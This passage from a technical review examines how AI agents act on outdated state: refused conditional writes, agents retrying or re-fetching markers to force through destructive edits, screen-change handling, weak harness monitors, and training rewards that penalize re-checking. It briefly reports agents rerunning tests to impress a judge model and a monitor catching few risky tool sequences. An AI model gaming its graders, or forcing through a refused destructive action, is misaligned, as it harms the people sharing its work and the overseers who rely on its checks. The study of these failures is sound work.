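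If a different system checks the agent's permission, another program can withdraw that permission between the check and the write. When Zheng and colleagues had a separate service confirm permission just before the write, 9.1% of the scripted writes were unsafe for this reason.

Some approvals come from a second model that judges the agent's plans. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines these approvals in systems that adjust themselves while they run. Such a system can change its own state after the second model has evaluated it, so an approval can become outdated even if no outsider touches anything. Approvals in these systems need an expiry time as well as a version.

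### After a refusal

In Zheng and colleagues' trials, the database needed only 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds for a conditional write. Recovering from a refused write takes much longer, because the agent has to read, think and write again, and some agents do this badly. In March 2026, one coding tool recorded 984 refused edits in a week, in 11 bursts of about 90 each. The files were safe, but the agent kept sending the same edit without reading the file again, up to 295 times in five minutes, even though a request with the old marker can never succeed.

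Getting a new marker and resending the same change is worse, because the change succeeds. In the branch example, the agent could fetch 9b7e310 and put that identifier into its command. The condition would then hold, and the command would delete the branch with the colleague's fix. A current marker shows that the harness has read the new state, but not that the model has reconsidered its decision.

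The wording of the refusal has a large effect on this. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on cases where no second attempt could be safe, and varied what they told the models after the refusal.

| What the model learned after the refusal | Tried again anyway |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
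| A requirement no longer holds, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which requirement failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

"The version has changed" sounds like a technical problem, while "validation has failed" gives the agent a reason to stop. Larger models would probably handle the vaguer messages better, but if the database has already worked out what failed, it can send a specific message without extra work.

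*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for several agents working on the same files. When the system refuses an agent's edit because the file has changed, it sends the agent the file's current text, a comparison with the version the agent last read, and a list of other files the agent has read that are now out of date. It then reserves the file for that agent for a short time. Without the reservation, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work and never finish.

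An agent can avoid wasted work by locking a record before reading it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends this when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate. An agent that can't get the lock drops the operation before doing much work on it. But nobody else can change the record while it is locked, and a model may think for minutes or a person may take hours to approve the action. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that waiting for locks and starting over are both too wasteful for agents, and proposes repairing only the part of the work that the conflict affects.

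### Screens that keep changing

Agents that operate a program through its screen usually have no marker to send with a click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes that, in a browser, software instead compare the page's content and layout just before each action with what the agent saw when planning it. If something relevant has changed, the software pauses the agent and notifies the user.

Pausing to think again can make things worse if the screen keeps changing. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had agents click a moving balloon or type a login code that was about to expire. They compared three responses to a change on the screen: carrying out the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and correcting only the position or code in the original action. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

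| Task | Original action | Model runs again | Corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the first row, the original click would have hit the balloon every time. The test software restarted the model once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, and the new call took so long that the second click always missed. Restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds, while a correction took about a thousandth of a second. Restarting worked only if the screen stayed the same afterward.

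A correction can't help when the right action itself has changed. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent had to decide again whether to buy or sell. The corrections were also specific to each task, and a general version might need another model call, with the same delay.

Su, Shao and colleagues used a small, fast model to watch the screen for the main model. It interrupts the main model when a dialog or an error appears, and cancels a click if the target has disappeared. On tasks with changing web pages, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. On ordinary desktop tasks, the success rate stayed about the same, but the agent spent 33% less time on steps other than reasoning.

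In these tests, a missed click and a wrong click count equally. When a click could delete something or make a payment, a wrong click is far worse than a missed one, so an agent that can't confirm what is under the cursor should not click. If the program has a command or web request that runs only when a stated condition holds, the agent would do better to use that instead of the screen.

### Instructions and enforcement

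An operator can tell the model to re-check, but there is little evidence that this works. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) compared such an instruction with stronger measures, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o. They tested it on TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and Slack. They judged that in 56 of these tasks, a later action relied on an earlier check that a change in between could invalidate.

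To add the instruction, a model rewrote each user's request to ask for a fresh check immediately before acting, or for one step that both checks and acts. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53. The researchers think the original requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice of tools.

They also built a monitor that stops the agent when it is about to use a risky pair of tools, one that reads something and one that acts on it. GPT-4o picked these pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans, probably because the descriptions don't show whether a given task depends on the order in which the tools are used.

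The last measure merged each risky pair of tools into one tool that reads and then acts without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the time between reading and acting from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three measures together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. In a set of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The fall in the average gap, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, is a more solid result. But Lilienthal and Hong counted opportunities for harm without changing anything during the runs, and a change could still occur within 0.08 seconds unless the receiving system checks a condition. A merged tool also acts before the model has seen what the reading returned, so it is safe only if someone has specified in advance which results should stop the action, as with the requirements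 in a database write.

Other instructions have done no better. In TicToc, reminding models that time had passed had little effect on when they repeated a tool call. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting whether its write would be unsafe. This is expected because a model's confidence can't reflect a change that nothing in its context reveals.

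A check in the harness runs whether or not the model initiates it, but it covers only the tools that the harness controls and usually leaves a short gap between the check and the action. A condition enforced by the receiving system closes that gap and works no matter which program made the conflicting change, but many actions, such as deleting a folder with an ordinary shell command, have no conditional form.

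Neither kind of enforcement helps an agent that has picked the wrong target. The storage volume that PocketOS lost may not have changed since the agent found it, in which case a version check would have passed. To guard against this mistake, a harness can refuse a destructive command unless the agent has just listed what the command will delete. The model or a person must still notice that the list includes the production database.

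## Does training teach agents that nothing changes, and can it teach otherwise?

In the training environments researchers have described for coding agents, usually nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Rereading a file therefore rarely raises the agent's score, and some reward schemes penalize it. Small models have learned to respond to outside changes when their training data included such changes, but that evidence comes from simulated conversations and simple tool-use tasks, which are much shorter than a real coding job.

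### A coding episode from start to finish

Besides training models on example dialogues, developers use reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model attempts each task several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a typical coding setup. Each attempt starts in a new copy of the sandbox, an isolated container that holds the project and its libraries. The builders pinned the versions of any libraries they had to install. An ordinary coding harness runs inside the container. When the agent finishes, the software checks the final state of the project, and the result determines the reward.

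The tasks come from the history of real projects. To build most of the containers for the benchmark *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent checks out the commit just before a programmer's proposed change and installs whatever is missing until the existing tests run. For most types of task, some tests must fail without the programmer's change and pass with it. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) installs every required library in the container in advance, so the tests don't need to download anything. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the tests run with networking switched off.

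During such an attempt, nobody else pushes a commit or edits a setting by hand. The only unexpected changes come from programs the agent started.

### Six dates in one container

The container also gives contradictory evidence about the date. For example, developers might train a model in April 2026 on a task they built in November 2025 from a March 2021 commit.

| Evidence | Date it suggests |
|---|---|
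| System clock | April 2026 |
| Last commit in the project's history | March 2021 |
| Modification times of the files | November 2025 |
| Pinned libraries | March 2021 or earlier |
| Libraries without a pin | Up to November 2025 |
| The model's own training data | Up to January 2026, say |

The clock is right because a container normally uses the clock of the machine it runs on. The other dates depend on how the builders prepared the task. *SWE-rebench V2* works out how to install each project once, from the project's latest task, and reuses that setup for older tasks, so the libraries can be newer than the code. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bug-finding, replaces the project's history with a single new commit, which removes the 2021 date from the log.

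An agent can usually ignore the contradiction, but *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) includes a case where it matters. A bug report for the date library Day.js gives a timestamp from the spring of 2020 and expects the text "4 months ago". That timestamp is now about six years old, so the expected text is wrong by the real clock. One agent reproduced the bug by freezing the test's clock at August 22, 2020.

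Few tests like this remain, because builders remove tests that give different results on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) runs each test suite three times to find them, and lists time-sensitive checks and outside services among the common causes. Builders would also remove a test that passed only in 2020, since it would now fail even with the correct fix. An agent that never checks the clock does no worse on the tests that remain.

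The clock has another bias, which doesn't come from filtering. Training finishes within months of the cutoff, before nearly all of the model's use. Unless the developers change the clock, the model gets no practice with the dates it will encounter during most of its deployment.

### What the reward pays for

The claim that such episodes discourage re-checking rests on arithmetic. It applies the earlier rule for re-checking, with reward in place of working time. A re-check is worthwhile when p × L > c, where p is the probability of an outside change, L is the reward at stake and c is the reward given up by re-checking.

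If only the agent changes the state, p is zero, and the second reading lowers the score by c, or leaves it unchanged if readings carry no penalty. With a reward of 1 at stake and a penalty of 0.01, the second reading raises the expected score once the probability of an outside change is above 1%.

(An agent can still benefit from re-reading in a frozen container if it has lost track of its own edits, for example after the harness has compacted its context. The argument applies to re-checking for changes made by others.)

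Some training does charge for tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of calls over a budget. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, train agents that answer questions with web search and other tools. They estimate how many calls each task needs, and count a call twice if it repeats an earlier one and returns much the same result. When the agent has gathered all the expected evidence and the prompt sets no effort level, a correct answer earns:

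reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − counted calls / budget)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the agent has used its full budget of five calls and would get a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If it reopens a page and finds it unchanged, that call counts twice and the reward falls to 0.81. If the page has changed, the call counts once and the reward is 0.90. Assuming a wrong answer gets no reward, reopening the page raises the expected reward only if the chance of a change is above about 17%, and few pages are that likely to change within a few minutes.

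Even a tiny penalty can have a large effect on training. One common method, which *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) adapts for coding agents, compares each attempt with others at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all succeed, but two of them include a needless second reading, which carries a penalty of 0.01. The rewards of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 0.0001 would give the same result. The effect is strongest on tasks the agent nearly always solves, because on other tasks the difference between success and failure outweighs the penalty. Some versions of the method leave out the division.

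### Rules against looking twice

Wang, Friedland and colleagues also penalize an agent for repeating a command within one stage of its work if none of its own tool calls has modified anything in between. A step in a successful attempt can earn 1.5, but a step that breaks this rule earns −1 on tasks where at least three quarters of the attempts succeed. Another rule penalizes commands that only wait. The rules have a good purpose, to stop agents from rerunning a test to impress the model that judges their work. But the first rule makes sense only if the agent is the only source of change. That is true in a sealed container, but on a shared server the rule would penalize the agent in the booking website example for listing the branch again at 10:45.

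*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for repeated calls to the same tool within one round. This penalty is less of a problem for re-checks after a long wait, because they would usually fall in a later round.

Repeated readings are often a real fault. *WebCoder* (2026) reports that they became more common when the reward fell during training, and less common when it recovered. In one case, the model cropped an image and opened the result twice, then cropped a larger area and opened that twice.

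Ye and colleagues come closest to directly measuring what such penalties do. Trained at the setting that saves the most calls, their 9-billion-parameter model made 3.42 tool calls per question instead of 8.26 on GAIA, a set of research-style questions, with about the same success rate. A judge model classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as adding nothing new, a category that includes rechecking a confirmed result. It classified the other 21% as necessary.

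The penalty reduces repetition, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also removed re-checks that would have caught a change. Many of the repeats came from loops in which the model was stuck. The high starting figure shows that the model looked too often before the penalty, which counts against the simple argument that ordinary training makes agents reluctant to look twice. In TicToc, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that models repeated tool calls largely regardless of how old the information was.

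### What an unchanging sandbox does to a model

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that static training weakens adaptation. The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple questions about places and calculations, one from example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Both trained in a sandbox whose tools always behaved the same way, and the researchers changed the tools afterward.

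When a tool returned nothing, not even an error message, both versions did worse, and they became less able to adapt as training continued. When a tool returned a message saying it was obsolete and naming a replacement, the version trained by reinforcement learning switched to the replacement, but the version trained on examples often continued as if the call had worked and made up a result.

The researchers then rewrote some of the example solutions to include an unexpected reply and a correct response to it. They also added unsolvable tasks and renamed tools. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the unchanged sandbox when a tool returned a message naming its replacement.

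| Training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −8.5 points |
| 800 steps on ordinary examples | −45.3 points |
| The same, with 20% altered examples | −7.7 points |
| The same, with 30% altered examples | −5.3 points |
| The same, with 40% altered examples | −7.8 points |

The original model may have lost little accuracy partly because it had less to lose. Still, the gap between the second and fourth rows is large, and only the training data differs between them. What the model learned was also quite specific to the examples it saw. Examples with unexpected replies alone nearly eliminated the loss, but the model still almost never declined a task that had become impossible.

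In these tests the tool reported the change, so they measure only whether an agent uses information it has been given. The booking website's agent also needed to find out about the colleague's push, which nothing had reported to it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* likewise covers only how agents use information they receive. It trains them to write down what they expect from an action, compare this with what they observe, and update their description of the situation. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, this raised the success rate on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated household from 70.8% to 79.1%.

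### Environments that move on their own

A training environment can teach an agent to check for changes unprompted only if it makes some changes without announcing them. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a simulated phone that has 12 apps. Messages arrive and events happen whether or not the agent acts, and the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if the friend later suggests another time.

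GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed 69% of the tasks that needed only a long series of actions, and 40% of those that required adapting to a change. It completed none of the tasks with deadlines, but 34% when the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so these results are weak evidence of how current models perform.

By default, Gaia2 notifies the agent of important events but not minor ones, so its scores mostly reflect how agents handle announced changes. However, designers can choose which events the platform announces, and turning off notifications for some changes would produce the kind of episode that the arithmetic shows is needed. Froger and colleagues present the benchmark as ready for reinforcement learning, but their experiments only evaluate existing models.

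The timing of changes during training matters too. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same platform, points out that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, time advances only when the agent acts and all new events arrive in the morning. An agent trained there could learn to check for changes only in the morning. The test by Liu and colleagues, in which a file changed right after the agent read it, would make a good template for training, but an agent trained only on such files would learn to read everything twice.

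Newer models still miss unannounced changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the rules of an environment partway through. Agents gave the same description before and after the change in 36% of the relevant episodes.

### Training with other dates

Developers could also vary the clock, but this teaches something only if the reward depends on the clock. The payment address in the booking website example would work well. The right answer for the same settings file is different in August and October, so an agent that ignores the clock gets one of them wrong. The file dates and commits should fit the chosen date, or the agent may learn that clocks are unreliable.

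The evidence for this remedy is indirect. TicToc showed that small models can learn through training to use message timestamps when deciding whether to repeat a call. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a model stated by shifting the years in its fine-tuning dialogues. Neither experiment tested an agent on a long task.

Training can also make a model prefer the newest facts it already has. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, with data up to September 2022, did best when they scored it against the answers for 2019. They fine-tuned it on answers for 2022, using questions it already had some chance of getting right, without mentioning a date in the prompt. Its score on other questions for 2022 rose by up to 62%. Another version learned to begin its answer with the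 year its knowledge of that question came from, which would be useful for an agent about to write a version number from memory.

This method brings a model closer to its cutoff but not past it. The model did better when the researchers aimed for 2021 than for 2022, probably because it had seen less text about 2022.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, instead trained twelve models from scratch for backtesting financial forecasts, each on web pages collected up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. They made each model's example dialogues from the same year's pages to keep out later facts. A strict cutoff doesn't teach a model to recognize questions about later events. When asked about Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer.

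Such a family would be valuable for research on outdated agents because its members differ mainly in the age of their knowledge. Running all twelve on the same task would show how much performance drops with each year of age. But with 1.3 billion parameters, these models are probably too small to work as coding agents.

### Scoring when the world changes

Builders freeze their environments because a score is hard to interpret if the right answer depends on when the agent ran. Saving web pages solves this, but as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an answer can match the saved copy and still be out of date. An agent that checks the live page and reports the new value would then lose reward for being up to date.

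A simulated world can change and still give repeatable scores if a script controls the changes, as in Gaia2. Its scoring software compares each change the agent makes with a list people prepared for the scenario. The software agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. Timing is still a problem because a slow or overloaded server gives the simulated world more time to change. Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during outages to correct for this.

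Reinforcement learning adds a less obvious problem if the script changes a file either in every attempt at a task or in none, and the training divides by the standard deviation as described above. Suppose half the attempts re-check and nothing else affects the reward. On tasks with a change, the attempts that re-check get +1 and the others get −1. On tasks without one, the signs are reversed, however small the penalty for a reading. Training therefore favors re-checking only when more than half of the tasks contain a change. Deciding separately for each attempt whether the file changes avoids this. An attempt that doesn't re-check will then sometimes score higher by luck, but on average re-checking earns more reward whenever p × L > c. This too is only an argument, but it would be easy to test.

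### The risk of needless checks

An agent that re-reads everything is slow and expensive, and may do worse. Ye and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model improved from 51.3% to 57.4% on GAIA while making half as many calls. In their 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the savings came from attempts that had run into the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those attempts had failed.

Pushing too hard in the other direction also does harm. On one set of simpler questions, the smaller model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. A rival method that Ye and colleagues reproduced left a 27-billion-parameter model making almost no tool calls. Gaia2 doesn't penalize readings, and there the models that made more calls tended to do better, though this may be because the stronger models had more useful things to look up.

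A fair score has to penalize both checking too often and checking too rarely. Su, Shao and colleagues do this for agents that operate a screen by adding the agent's idle time to a fixed penalty for each step it wastes by looking too early or acting on an outdated screen. In coding, the episodes would also need cues that show where changes are likely, such as whether several people use a branch or only the agent can reach a scratch file. Otherwise the agent can learn how often to check, but not where. The penalty for repeated commands could then exempt commands that check anything others can modify.

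A warning in the prompt may be an easier way to get some of the benefit. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model estimates a steady drift in a simulated robot's movements. When the drift reversed, the model detected the change one call late. With one added sentence that said the drift might change and instructed the model to give the latest value, it detected the change at the first call after the reversal. When there was no drift, the success rate was 89% with the sentence and 91% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 45 episodes.

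The penalties in training also have to reflect how much harm a mistake would do in real use. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.01 for each check, a mistake loses the agent 100 times as much reward as a check. For the branch deletion in the booking website example, the ratio was 100,000. An agent that has learned the first ratio will skip checks that the second one justifies. In a disposable container, deleting a colleague's branch loses no more reward than failing any other test, unless the developers give it a much larger penalty.
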